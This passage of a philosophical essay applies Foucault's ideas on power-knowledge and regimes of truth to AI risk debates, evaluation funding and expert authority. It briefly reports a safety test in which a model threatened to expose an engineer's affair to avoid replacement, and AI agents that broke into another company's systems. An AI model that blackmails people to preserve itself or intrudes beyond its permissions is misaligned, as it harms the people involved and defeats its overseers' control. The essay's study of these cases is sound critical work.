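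Srinivasan reads Foucault as asking what our ways of describing the world do, including which practices they support and which possibilities they close off. Unlike some readers, she does not treat his histories of psychiatry and the prison as debunking arguments. She compares him with the historian Samuel Moyn, who connects the rise of human rights in the 1970s with the collapse of the post-war order. Moyn argues that talk of human rights helped to legitimise Western intervention and drew attention away from inequality. He can say this without denying that people have rights.

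Koopman (2009), in *Two uses of genealogy*, ascribes to Foucault a use of history that he calls problematization. His version of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A practice took shape when people came to see something as a problem and accepted certain things as possible solutions.
2. This depended on conditions that could have been different.
3. So people can reopen the problem and look for other solutions.

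Neither the premises nor the conclusion concerns whether any belief is true. Koopman contrasts Foucault with Nietzsche, who used genealogy to discredit morality, and with the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who used it to defend the value of truth. He thinks Williams's defence rests on a thought experiment about what any society needs, and that the history adds little support. In his view, all a genealogist can prove about the present is that it "need not be the way that it is". According to *Genealogy as Critique*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece on his later book, Koopman considers Foucault's genealogies better because Nietzsche and Williams tried to get more from genealogy than it can give.

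Koopman gives the same answer to the American philosopher Nancy Fraser, who accused Foucault of drawing moral conclusions from historical facts. He says Foucault drew no such conclusions, and quotes his remark that his point was "not that everything is bad, but that everything is dangerous". This clears Foucault of the genetic fallacy, but it makes him seem more neutral than he often sounds. Few people finish *Discipline and Punish* with as good an opinion of prisons as they had before, and Foucault is unlikely to have been surprised by that.

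Lorenzini, in *On Possibilising Genealogy*, thinks that Koopman concedes too much to Fraser. He argues that from 1978 on Foucault was also writing a history of people who refused to be governed in a certain way, and that such people appear in nearly all his genealogies. Foucault lectured on the 1639 rebels of Normandy, and on women diagnosed as hysterics who resisted their doctors. Lorenzini calls this kind of history "possibilising" because it shows readers that other people did live or act differently. He also argues that it makes readers part of a "we" with those people, and commits readers to continuing the struggle in some form.

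That last step is the weakest part of his argument, because history contains many struggles and readers still have to choose among them. Lorenzini considers the objection that neo-Nazis could write this kind of history about the defeated Nazis. He rejects such a history because its "we" is fixed in advance and excludes other people. This is a good reason, but it is a moral standard that doesn't come from the history itself. A historian of AI could likewise present the extropians as rebels against the limits of the human body, or workers who resisted automation as rebels against their employers. The history would show readers that both kinds of rebellion are possible, but they would need other reasons to join one.

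The more modest conclusion, that things could be arranged differently, is still useful for thinking about AI. Wiener worried about both automatic factories and losing control of machines. By 2023, some experts worked on jobs and others on loss of control, and they often argued about which deserved more attention. Wiener's example shows that nobody has to divide the subject this way, and people can combine the two concerns again without agreeing on how likely extinction is.

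## The power-knowledge thesis and its rival readings

A genealogist who shows that a practice could have turned out differently still has to explain why it lasts. In the mid-1970s, Foucault argued that people's ways of controlling one another and their ways of knowing one another sustain each other, and he called the pair *pouvoir-savoir*, or power-knowledge. The idea appeals to critics who notice that AI companies fund research into the dangers of their own products and decide who may test them. What those facts imply depends on what the thesis means, and readers have interpreted it in at least five ways.

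### What Foucault claimed

Foucault stated the thesis most boldly in *Discipline and Punish*, in a passage that Jensen and Richardson, who write about planning in Europe, quote at length. He wrote that power produces knowledge, and proposed dropping the common assumption that knowledge grows only where power leaves it alone. He claimed that "there is no power relation without the correlative constitution of a field of knowledge" and, conversely, that all knowledge presupposes power relations and helps to set them up.

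Foucault used "power" and "knowledge" in senses that differ somewhat from everyday English. In "What Is Critique?", a 1978 lecture published in *The Politics of Truth* (2007), he used *savoir* for whatever people in a given field accept as knowledge at a given time. This includes the measurement of criminals' skulls as well as the periodic table, so the thesis doesn't mean that power makes anything true. In *Foucault Interview*, he explained that taking someone by the hand and forcing them to go somewhere is only physical force, whereas he exercises power when he uses his age, position or knowledge to influence a person who remains free.

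In the interview *Truth and Power*, Foucault doubted that people would obey power if it only forbade things. He thought they accept it because it also produces pleasure, knowledge and discourse.

In his lectures at the Collège de France in early 1976, Foucault argued against treating power as a possession that a king or a class has and everyone else lacks, since the same person is subject to it in one relation and exercises it in another. He ended the course by describing a kind of power that had developed since the eighteenth century, which governments use on whole populations by managing birth rates, epidemics and old age. Officials needed statistics to do this, and statisticians had little data until officials began collecting it. He saw nuclear weapons as a paradox, because a state whose business was keeping people alive could now kill everyone.

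In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality*, published later that year, he argued that doctors, priests and teachers had made people say a great deal about sex, contrary to the belief that the Victorians simply silenced it. Earlier courts had dealt with forbidden acts, but nineteenth-century doctors wrote about the homosexual as a type of person with a past and a character. The label helped the authorities control people, some of whom then used the doctors' vocabulary to demand recognition.

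### The prison and the delinquent

Foucault's fullest example is the prison. Around 1800, European states were replacing public executions and torture with imprisonment. The new prisons used techniques also common in barracks, schools and factories. In a chapter on training, Foucault lists these as observation from above, judgement against a norm, and the examination, which combines the two. A teacher who sets an examination ranks the pupils and acquires a record of each one.

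Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, a prison design, put a watchtower in the middle of a ring of cells, so that an inmate could never tell whether a guard was looking at him. Foucault, excerpted in New Learning Online's *Michel Foucault on the Power Dynamics in Modern Institutions*, calls this inmate "the object of information, never a subject in communication".

A judge needs to know what a man did, but a warder who hopes to reform him needs to know what sort of man he is. Prisons therefore began to keep files on inmates' childhoods, habits and progress. Foucault argued that these files produced a new object of study, the delinquent, whose whole life seemed to lead up to his crime. Criminologists relied on prisons for delinquents to study, and officials relied on criminologists for reasons to fit the punishment to the individual.

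From the 1820s critics complained that prisons turned out repeat offenders, and the usual answer was to run prisons better. Foucault suggested, more speculatively, that this failure was useful because it gathered scattered lawbreaking into a small group of known offenders, whom the police could watch and recruit as informers. This is the weaker half of his argument. Released prisoners may have been useful to the police, but prisons did not necessarily last for that reason. Perhaps nobody could agree on what should replace them. According to *The Cambridge Introduction to Michel Foucault*, the book is not a programme of reform.

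### Two harder cases

Foucault chose the prison because it suited his thesis, so the thesis needs testing on other cases, such as nuclear physics. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for fission in Berlin at the end of 1938, with modest equipment. By the end of 1945 the American government had spent about two billion dollars on the bomb, and had decided which physicists worked on what and whom they could tell. American physicists had already begun to hold back papers on fission in 1940. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that such papers had disappeared from the journals, and wrote to Stalin in 1942 that he took this as a sign of secret research. Governments decided who knew what and how fast the field grew, but they could not change how much uranium a bomb needs, which was the same in the United States and the Soviet Union.

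AI safety evaluation is newer and less settled. Evaluators test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help build a weapon, or whether it misbehaves when its overseers seem to be absent. Open Philanthropy, for years the largest charitable funder of such work, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Early in 2025 it planned to spend about $40 million on one round of technical grants. That July the British government's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, with Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among the backers. AI companies also employ many safety researchers, but they don't publish full accounts of the cost, so outsiders can't work out their share of total spending.

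Companies control most of the computing power too. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that companies' share had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and that about three-quarters of the total was in the United States. Their data covered only a minority of the world's capacity. Safety researchers at a company compete with their colleagues for computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to its team working on controlling superintelligence, but *Fortune* reported a year later that the team never received it.

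A company also decides which outsiders may test a model before release. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI agents, has said it takes no payment from companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access and computing credits. In August 2024 the American government's AI safety institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before and after release. The two companies tested each other's models in the summer of 2025.

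### The slogan that knowledge is power

Foucault did not equate knowledge with power, though many people know him only as the man who said that knowledge is power. In a 1983 interview with Gérard Raulet, reprinted in *Politics Philosophy Culture*, he said that when he read this thesis, "I begin to laugh, since studying their relation is precisely my problem". If the two were identical, he added, he would not have had to study them and would have saved himself a lot of fatigue. In the same interview he complained about how quickly his books turned into slogans, which took fifteen years for the one on madness and three weeks for the one on sexuality.

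An author can be wrong about what his books imply, so Foucault's denial does not settle the matter, but specific cases do. The critics who counted repeat offenders in the 1820s knew something about prisons, though they had little power to change them. Physicists without influence can be right about uranium. Anyone who equated knowledge with power would have to say that a model is safe once a sufficiently powerful institution certifies it. Yet in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, even though OpenAI was one of the most powerful companies in the field.

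### Power as a cause of belief

A more plausible version is that powerful people get others to believe what suits them, which does happen. Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics, won Stalin's backing, and geneticists who disagreed lost their jobs and in some cases their lives. In *Truth and Power*, Foucault recalled that the Lysenko affair had raised questions about power and knowledge when he was a student.

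The prison does not fit this pattern well. Nobody ordered criminologists to invent the delinquent, and many prison reformers sincerely wanted to improve the inmates. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, modern forms of knowledge have served the bourgeoisie above all others, but the ruling classes don't know how they do it and could not do it without the officials and the governed. In physics, American and Soviet scientists arrived at the same numbers even though their governments wanted opposite things.

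On this reading, AI safety researchers would find what their funders want, which is at least possible to check. Reviews of drug trials have found that studies paid for by the manufacturer tend to reach conclusions more favourable to its drug, and evaluations of AI could have the same bias. But the funders of AI safety want different things. A donor who fears extinction may encourage alarming results, while a company with a model to sell may prefer reassuring ones. At least one result also seems to have gone against the funder's interest. When Anthropic tested the models of its rival OpenAI in 2025, it reported that OpenAI's reasoning models had behaved as well as Anthropic's or better overall in its simulations.

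### Practices that support one another

Joseph Rouse, an American philosopher of science, gives the most developed of the sympathetic readings. Foucault wrote more directly about power than about knowledge in these years, so in his chapter *Power/Knowledge* (2005) Rouse builds his account of knowledge on Foucault's remarks about power. In Shove, Baeriswyl and Rouse's *An Interview with Joseph Rouse* (2025), he describes power as running through people's dealings with one another, as small actions affect what others can then do. Participants in a practice depend on one another and on their equipment, but they need not share goals or assumptions.

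A teacher's mark, for example, has consequences for a pupil only because employers and universities act on it, and they do so partly because teachers keep giving marks. Nobody in this arrangement holds all the power. If employers began setting their own tests, the teacher's mark would soon matter less, however well she marked.

Criminology fits this description closely, since warders, doctors and judges wanted different things but relied on one another's files. Rouse means it to cover physics as well, because he thinks the division between the natural and the social world is a false one. A physicist's measurement counts as knowledge when other laboratories can use it. To do so they need uranium, instruments and training, and agreement among them does not change how the uranium behaves. Rouse's stress on equipment and materials therefore keeps his account from reducing knowledge to whatever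 a group accepts.

The score from an AI safety evaluation gains force when a company makes a release depend on it, when a government writes it into guidance, and when another evaluator reuses the test. A company may then train its models with the test in mind. On Rouse's reading, one would ask who relies on the score and what they would do without it, which is a separate question from whether the score is accurate. The answers would show how the companies' control of access matters. If a company withdrew access, evaluators could no longer produce new scores, and a government that relied on them would have to take the company's word or find another way to check.

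The account's weakness is that it is hard to say what would count against it. Any field that lasts will have institutions behind it, and one can always describe the two as supporting each other. Cases where that support fails are more informative. If evaluators lost their access and officials kept citing the same conclusions just as confidently, the tests had probably mattered less than they seemed to.

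Nancy Fraser and Jürgen Habermas asked why anyone should resist power if it is everywhere and Foucault has no standard for telling acceptable forms from unacceptable ones. In *Review of The Cambridge Companion to Foucault*, Martens reports Rouse's answer that Foucault saw both power and knowledge as dynamic, but thinks the objection remains strong.

### A grid for analysis

"What Is Critique?" supports a much more cautious reading. Foucault told his audience that knowledge and power are "only an analytical grid" and that the terms have a purely methodological function. An analyst using the grid asks how a piece of knowledge came to have effects of power and how a form of coercion came to look rational and technically efficient, not whether the knowledge is true or well founded. She must also name the particular piece of knowledge and the particular mechanism each time, because Foucault warned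 against imagining one Knowledge or one Power at work by itself.

He said much the same in 1983, when he told Raulet that he had no theory of power and that no general law connects forms of reasoning with procedures of domination. This is hard to reconcile with *Discipline and Punish*, where he wrote that no relation of power exists without a field of knowledge, and even with the 1978 lecture. A few sentences after introducing the grid in that lecture, Foucault says that nothing can exist as an element of knowledge without rules and without some power to constrain or encourage, which is a claim about the world that could be false.

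In Foucault's more cautious account, power-knowledge is a grid for analysis, which can be useful or useless but not true or false. A historian of criminology would use it to look for the prison files, and a historian of physics to look for the rules on secrecy. Someone studying AI would ask which evaluation, paid for by whom, changed which decision. The complaint that big technology companies fund safety research is far too vague to answer that question. A critic also could not cite the grid as evidence that the research serves the companies, because it is only a guide to where to look. Many critics want the thesis to supply such evidence, but on this reading they have to find it themselves.

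### The human sciences only

In *Truth and Power*, Foucault explained why he had started with psychiatry. He thought it would be "an excessively complicated question" to ask how theoretical physics or organic chemistry relates to political and economic structures. Psychiatry was a more "dubious" science with close links to institutions and social regulation, so he expected the connections to be easier to grasp.

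Some readers conclude that Foucault meant the thesis only for the sciences of human beings. In *Foucault's naturalism*, D'Cruz (2024) stresses his respect for the natural sciences and argues that critics who accuse him of reducing knowledge to power mistake a historical project for a theory of how to justify beliefs. The historian Philipp Sarasin told the journal CJLPA that Foucault was critical of dubious sciences such as psychiatry but "absolutely endorsed" the hard natural sciences, including biomedical knowledge of viruses. According to Sarasin, Foucault's lectures of the late 1970s even described the possible release of dangerous viruses as an absolute threat, alongside nuclear war.

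Foucault thought physics was too complicated a case to begin with, but he did not say it was exempt from the link between power and knowledge. In *Discipline and Punish* he suggested that the natural sciences also had roots in a technique of power, the judicial investigation, in which an official established facts by questioning witnesses, but that they later broke away from it. The sciences of man grew out of the examination, and he thought they had never really escaped the discipline that went with it.

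This version handles the first two cases best. In a 1975 interview Foucault called criminologists' writings staggering, and wondered whether the system needed them so urgently that they did not have to be coherent. Nobody could say the same of nuclear physics, where other physicists could repeat a measurement even if a government kept it secret.

The important question for AI safety evaluation is how independent it can become from the people who control it. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with enough computing power can rerun a test. With a closed model, outsiders need permission, and they may not be able to check whether the company has altered the model since the last test. Although the field studies machines rather than people, its independence still depends on access, which is very uneven.

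### Do the warnings serve the companies?

People who defend the companies' warnings often argue that businesses seldom call their own products dangerous. Cigarette makers, for example, denied for decades that smoking causes cancer. Some courts admit second-hand reports of statements that damage the speaker, on the theory that people rarely say such things unless they believe them. By the same logic, a warning from Sam Altman or Dario Amodei is better evidence than one from a campaigner, because a company is unlikely to issue a warning that hurts its business unless the warning is true.

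The reply is that a warning can also benefit the company that gives it. A company that describes its technology as enormously dangerous implies that the technology is enormously powerful and that its own experts understand the danger best. Governments then ask those experts for advice. New rules may also help a large company, which can afford a compliance department when a small competitor may not be able to. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most capable models. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act. Together these facts suggest that OpenAI wanted rules of a certain kind, though they are also compatible with an honest belief that the European rules were badly designed.

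California offered a better test in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and made them liable for some catastrophes. OpenAI opposed it, saying such rules should be federal. Anthropic, after winning amendments, wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The governor vetoed the bill. OpenAI's opposition would be odd if warnings were simply a way of obtaining regulation, though one might have expected more enthusiasm from both companies if the warnings came purely from conscience.

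Much of the dispute concerns whether the executives are sincere, but on Foucault's account this matters less than either side supposes. He remarked that people know what they do, and often why, but not what effects their actions have. An executive may be sincerely afraid and still gain influence by saying so. Evidence that the warnings bring influence therefore does not establish bad faith, nor does evidence of good faith show that the influence is harmless. Studies of company documents can show how firms describe the danger, but they do not settle whether the executives are sincere or whether their influence does harm.

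A prediction about a future system does not implicate any product on sale today, but an admission that current agents broke into another company's computers invites lawsuits and gives customers a reason to leave. Under the argument about self-interest, such an admission therefore deserves far more weight than a signature on a one-sentence statement.

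## Regimes of truth and the specific intellectual

How far an admission by an AI company outweighs a signature depends partly on what the listener's society accepts as evidence. Courts, newspapers and ministries have settled ways of sorting statements, and Foucault called such an arrangement a regime of truth. He first used the term in *Discipline and Punish* and explained it in the 1976 interview *Truth and Power*, when the interviewers asked what use his work could be in political struggles. He answered in writing, and listed what a regime of truth includes:

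- the kinds of discourse that a society accepts and treats as true
- the mechanisms and authorities that let people tell true statements from false ones
- the ways in which it sanctions each
- the techniques it values for getting at the truth
- the standing of the people whose job is to say what counts as true

A criminal trial has every element of what Foucault called a regime of truth. Witnesses give sworn testimony, a jury decides whom to believe, liars risk prosecution for perjury, lawyers cross-examine, and the court treats a pathologist differently from a passer-by. Foucault called his account confused and uncertain, and asked readers to take it as a hypothesis.

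### Five traits of truth in modern societies

Foucault also named five traits of the "political economy" of truth in societies like his own. All five appear in how governments and companies now handle AI risk.

Modern societies expect truth to take a scientific form and to come from scientific institutions. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit, gives warnings about AI that form. Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition, in January 2025, and thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. The report reviews published research and makes no policy recommendations. It reported that some experts think loss of control is implausible and others think it is likely, which gave their disagreement citations and official backing.

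Truth is also in constant economic and political demand. Ministers wanted to know what the newest models could do, and in November 2023 Britain and the United States announced institutes to find out. What they wanted to know soon changed. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

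Foucault thought that truth circulates very widely, through schools and the news. AI companies publish system cards, documents that describe a new model and report how it behaved in tests. In one test reported in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's testers cast the model as an office assistant at a fictional company. They let it read emails showing that the company planned to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of trials. Newspapers around the world reported this, but fewer readers will have learned that the testers had deliberately left the model little choice except blackmail or accepting its replacement.

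Foucault said that a few large institutions control how truth is produced and passed on, and that their control is "dominant if not exclusive". His examples were universities, the army, the media and writing. For AI, companies belong on the list too, since the company that builds a model usually also designs the tests, runs most of them and writes the system card. Outside testers sometimes contribute, so the company's control is not exclusive.

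Finally, people fight over truth. Campaigners quote the numbers from expert surveys, for example, while sceptics ask who answered. In a large survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on how the question was asked, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

These traits fit AI risk easily, but they also fit weather forecasting. It is scientific in form, in constant demand, widely broadcast, dependent on a few large agencies and occasionally the subject of political quarrels, and none of this is a reason to trust tomorrow's forecast less. Foucault's list leaves out how often people can check a claim against what happens. They can check weather forecasts every day, but they can check a system card only if the company lets them use the same model, and they can't check a forecast of extinction at all.

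### Universal and specific intellectuals

Foucault describes the people who speak in such a regime by contrasting two kinds of intellectual. For a long time, he said, the left-wing intellectual spoke as the conscience of everyone. This universal intellectual descended from the man of law who invoked justice against a despot, with Voltaire as the model, and took his fullest form in the great writer. The specific intellectual descends from the expert and intervenes in politics from his own workplace, such as a hospital or laboratory, using what he knows from his work.

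The universal and the specific intellectual can overlap. Foucault thought Émile Zola was a universal intellectual who filled out his speeches with evolutionary theory and medical classifications that he grasped very poorly. He traced the specific intellectual back to Darwin, or rather to the evolutionists who came after him and used their science in arguments about socialism, crime and eugenics.

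Foucault saw J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, as the turning point. Oppenheimer could intervene because he had a direct, local connection to nuclear physics and its institutions. Because the bomb threatened the whole human race, he could also speak for everyone. Foucault thought Oppenheimer was the first intellectual whom political authorities hounded for the knowledge he had rather than for his general opinions.

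That last claim is doubtful. The American government withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, after hearings that covered his old communist friendships and his advice against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Inquisition had already condemned Galileo over a claim in astronomy. The rest of the description is more useful because it identifies a weak point. Oppenheimer's training let him predict how large an explosion would be, but not whether the Soviet Union would hold back if the United States did, and much of the argument about the hydrogen bomb depended on that question.

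Foucault named computer experts, along with nuclear scientists and pharmacologists, among the specialists who would have to accept political responsibilities whether they liked it or not. He thought it a dangerous error to disregard them because their subject was too technical for the public, or because they served the state or capital. He agreed that they often served the state or capital, but said this showed how strategic their position was. He also saw a risk that specialists could get stuck in local disputes, or let parties and trade unions manipulate them. His example was the French campaign over prisons, in which he had been active. It had developed in isolation among social workers and former prisoners, and took up a naive picture of the criminal as a pure rebel that most people had good reason to reject.

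### Hinton and Bengio

Like Oppenheimer, Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio helped to make the thing they warn about. Hinton did much to develop the method by which neural networks learn from their errors, and Bengio built early language models that used such networks. They can therefore say with authority that developers do not write a network's behaviour line by line, and so cannot tell what it will do just by reading the code. Hinton has also explained that identical copies of a digital model can learn different things and share everything they learn, which people cannot do. This argument, which falls within his field, did a lot to change his mind about the danger.

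In December 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%. Nothing in the study of neural networks yields such a figure. He supported the worry by asking how many examples people know of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and offered a baby's control of its mother as almost the only case. A neuroscientist or a novelist is as well placed as he is to assess this analogy from family life.

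Hinton has made this kind of mistake before. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years neural networks would obviously read scans better than they did. He understood the networks very well, and they did become good at reading scans. But he knew much less about what radiologists do besides reading scans and how hospitals adopt machines, and hospitals still employ plenty of radiologists. The mistake doesn't show that he is wrong about extinction, but it does show that his judgement needs support from other people's on questions beyond how the networks work.

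Bengio's position is a little different. As chair of the International AI Safety Report, he speaks for a body of research and has to present the views of experts who think he worries too much. When he recommends treaties or regulation, he relies on judgements about how states and companies behave, for which he has no special training. In 2024 he and Hinton published a paper on extreme AI risks in *Science* with 23 co-authors, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Including other specialists is a sensible way to fill gaps in expertise, but their reputations do not make forecasts into established findings.

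Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, has put the chance of catastrophe below 1%. The three know roughly the same things about how the machines learn, so that knowledge alone cannot explain the disagreement. LeCun disagrees with Hinton about what the machines will be like, whereas Oppenheimer's critics accepted that atomic bombs worked and disagreed with him about what to do. Hinton is therefore harder to defend as a specialist than Oppenheimer was, because his technical claim is disputed as well as the conclusions he draws from it.

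The authorities took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, whereas Hinton has won a Nobel Prize and governments have asked Bengio for advice. However, some less famous researchers have taken real risks by speaking out.

### What the experts know about the argument

If eminent specialists disagree, one might survey more of them and see what correlates with each opinion. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) did this by asking 111 people who worked or published in AI how well they knew certain terms from machine learning and AI safety, and whether they agreed with nine statements.

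Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn a misbehaving system off. People who believed that advanced systems will spontaneously develop a drive to preserve themselves tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field drew these clusters of opinions from a network of correlations, some as low as 0.25. They do not show that experts divide neatly into two camps, and many people probably hold some views from each.

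Only 21% of the respondents knew instrumental convergence "well" or "a fair amount". Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field's summary gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which does not match his results. Respondents who knew the safety terms were less inclined to dismiss the danger. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

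Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that risks are overstated was 0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to learn the vocabulary, so the influence could run the other way. Field gave respondents a short passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, and their opinions hardly moved. One short text is a weak test, but if unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, one might have expected opinions to move a little more.

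The sample is also small and may be unrepresentative. About a tenth of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey.

Foucault's question about standing also applies to the survey. Field treats knowledge of terms such as "coherent extrapolated volition", which Eliezer Yudkowsky coined, as a measure of literacy in AI safety. To an outsider, it may look more like a measure of having read the same forums. Field also tested terms from ordinary machine learning, which the most concerned respondents knew slightly less well.

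About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% thought such risks were overstated and 42% thought AGI was too far off to worry about. Some must have agreed that the danger deserves concern without feeling that they had to do much about it. Foucault addressed this kind of gap between belief and obligation in his later account of regimes of truth.

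### "It is true, therefore I submit"

In his lectures of early 1980, *On the Government of the Living*, Foucault said he wanted to get rid of the notion of power-knowledge and study government through truth instead. Lorenzini (2020), in *Anarcheology and the Emergence of the Alethurgic Subject*, compares Foucault's two definitions of a regime of truth. In 1976 Foucault defined it as a society's system for producing and using true statements. In 1980 he defined it as that which "determines the obligations of individuals with regard to the procedures of manifestation ...".

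Foucault's main example of a regime of truth was Christian confession. A monk had to obey his superior, and also to examine his thoughts and say what he found there. Gros (2014), in *Confess and Obey*, describes this as a demand to speak about oneself in order to submit better to others. The monk spoke because his institution required it and he accepted the requirement, not because the truth about his desires forced him to say it aloud.

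Lorenzini (2016), in *Daniele Lorenzini on On the Government of the Living*, explains that Foucault saw an unspoken commitment behind every argument, of the form "it is true, therefore I submit". The "therefore" does not come from the truth itself. Foucault applied this even to Descartes, since someone can say "I think, therefore I am" only if she and her society have already counted her as sane.

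The argument is stronger for actions than for beliefs. Someone who sees rain through the window can hardly choose not to believe it is raining, and nobody needs to impose that belief on her. But whether she should cancel her picnic depends on what else she cares about.

In *The Force of Truth* (2023), Lorenzini uses this gap to distinguish games of truth from regimes of truth, a distinction Ariano (2023) summarises in *Regimi di verità foucaultiani e atti linguistici austiniani*. A game of truth is a set of rules for forming and checking statements, which its participants can judge from the inside. A regime of truth leads people to accept the results as a reason to live in a certain way. The same game can therefore support opposite regimes. When doctors tried to treat homosexuality with hormones, some of the men concerned replied, without having to dispute what hormones do, that they did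 not want them, or that if they did, they would want women's hormones, to become women.

People arguing about AI often present a choice about what to do as part of the science. A campaigner does this by saying that the experts agree and so we must pause, and an investor does it by saying that nothing is proven and so we must carry on. Yet people who accept similar odds can reach opposite conclusions. Someone who accepts a 10% chance of extinction may conclude that companies should stop, while founders of AI companies have accepted similar odds and concluded that, since somebody will build the technology, careful people should build it first.

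### Does this make truth relative?

Many philosophers think that "regime of truth" means that a statement can be true in one society and false in another. Hilary Putnam and Charles Taylor accused Foucault of relativism, and more recently Lee McIntyre has suggested that right-wing politicians borrow postmodern arguments to attack science. Foucault gave his critics material in *Truth and Power*, where he wrote that "truth is already power" and proposed to understand "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements.

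In the same answer, however, he said that by truth he meant the rules by which people separate true from false and attach power to what they call true, not the truths they discover and accept. "Truth" was an unfortunate choice of word, and "regime of acceptance" would have caused less confusion. Lorenzini and Tiisala (2023), in *The architectonic of Foucault's critique*, add that the phrase "politics of truth" would be pointless if truth were simply power.

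Lorenzini's distinction gives a fuller answer, since a critic can question the demand to live by a result without questioning the result. Ariano thinks this answer has a drawback. On Foucault's account, prisons made the delinquent an object of study before anybody could submit to the truth about him. If regimes of truth also produce games of truth, a critic who looks only at the "therefore", the step from a result to the demand to live by it, will miss how the questions were chosen.

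Both points apply to the British institute that stopped focusing on bias. The government's decision affected which facts about AI its own experts would establish, and Ariano is right that this comes before deciding what to do about those facts. But the decision did not change the models, so any bias they had in January 2025 was still there in March.

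## Setting aside the question of truth

A historian could find out why the British institute stopped focusing on bias without knowing how biased any model was. She would read the government's papers and talk to officials. Scholars call this bracketing, which means leaving aside, as a matter of method, whether the statements under study are true. The term comes from the German philosopher Edmund Husserl, who proposed in 1913 that philosophers bracket their ordinary belief in the world so that they could examine how things appear to them.

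Bracketing the question of truth suits a historian of AI warnings, because she cannot find out whether AI will cause extinction and her readers disagree about it. But she risks later assuming an answer to the question she set aside.

### What Foucault set aside

In his archaeological period, Foucault set several things aside before he described anything. He began with the groupings that historians take for granted, above all the book and the author's collected works (Foucault, 1969). A book's sentences depend on other books, even though the book seems an obvious unit because it takes up a definite space and has a price. A historian of AI warnings who followed him would not treat Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as self-contained.

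He also set truth aside, and explained why in "Questions of Method", a 1978 discussion with historians that appears in English in *The Foucault Effect* (1991). By the production of truth, he said, he meant the way people set up a field in which it makes sense to sort statements into true and false, not the making of true statements. He took the same line in *Foucault*, a dictionary entry about himself that he wrote under the pseudonym Maurice Florence, where he said that games of truth are not "the discovery of true things".

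In *Truth and Power*, Foucault distrusted the word "ideology" partly because anyone who uses it is contrasting ideology with something that is supposed to count as truth. He preferred to study how effects of truth arise "within discourses which in themselves are neither true nor false". An effect of truth is what happens because people accept a statement as true, as when a court shortens a prison sentence because it believes a psychiatrist's testimony.

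Foucault may have meant by "neither true nor false" that a discourse, like a language, can't itself be true or false, although the statements in it can. Or he may have been thinking of sciences such as psychiatry, in which many statements were too vague to test. He is unlikely to have meant that experts never say anything true, because earlier in the interview he describes scientifically acceptable propositions as ones that scientists can verify or falsify. On either of the first two readings, a claim precise enough to check, such as the claim that a particular model will resist being switched off, can still be true or false.

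### Bracketing meaning as well as truth

Dreyfus and Rabinow argue that Foucault went further than Husserl and practised a double bracketing, in which the archaeologist stays neutral about whether what they call serious speech acts are true and also about whether they make sense. A serious speech act is a statement that carries authority because the speaker has met some institutional test. "It is going to rain" is an ordinary remark from a neighbour but a serious speech act from a spokesman for the National Weather Service.

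Their example is Pomme, an eighteenth-century doctor who described a woman soaking in baths for ten months until parts of her inner organs peeled off. A modern reader wants to say that this is false, or that Pomme cannot have meant it literally. Foucault instead asked what allowed a doctor of that time to write this and have other doctors take it seriously.

Dreyfus and Rabinow think the archaeological method defeats itself. The archaeologist wants readers to accept his own descriptions as accurate, so he needs the notion of truth that he has set aside. He also has to decide when two texts contain the same statement, which he cannot do without understanding them. They write that once he has bracketed truth, meaning and seriousness, "there seems to be no way to get them back".

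The objection about truth is weaker than it looks. A historian can leave open whether Pomme's report was true while insisting that Pomme wrote it. She gets into trouble only if she brackets every claim, including her own. The objection about meaning is harder to answer. The researchers who defined frontier AI in July 2023 and the governments that defined it that November were making different statements, and nobody could see this without understanding what each group was talking about. A student of AI warnings therefore does better to bracket only their truth. She needs to understand the argument about badly specified goals at least well enough to notice when a speaker changes it.

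### Bloor's symmetry principle

David Bloor, a sociologist of science at Edinburgh, proposed a related rule in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). His symmetry principle requires a sociologist to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes.

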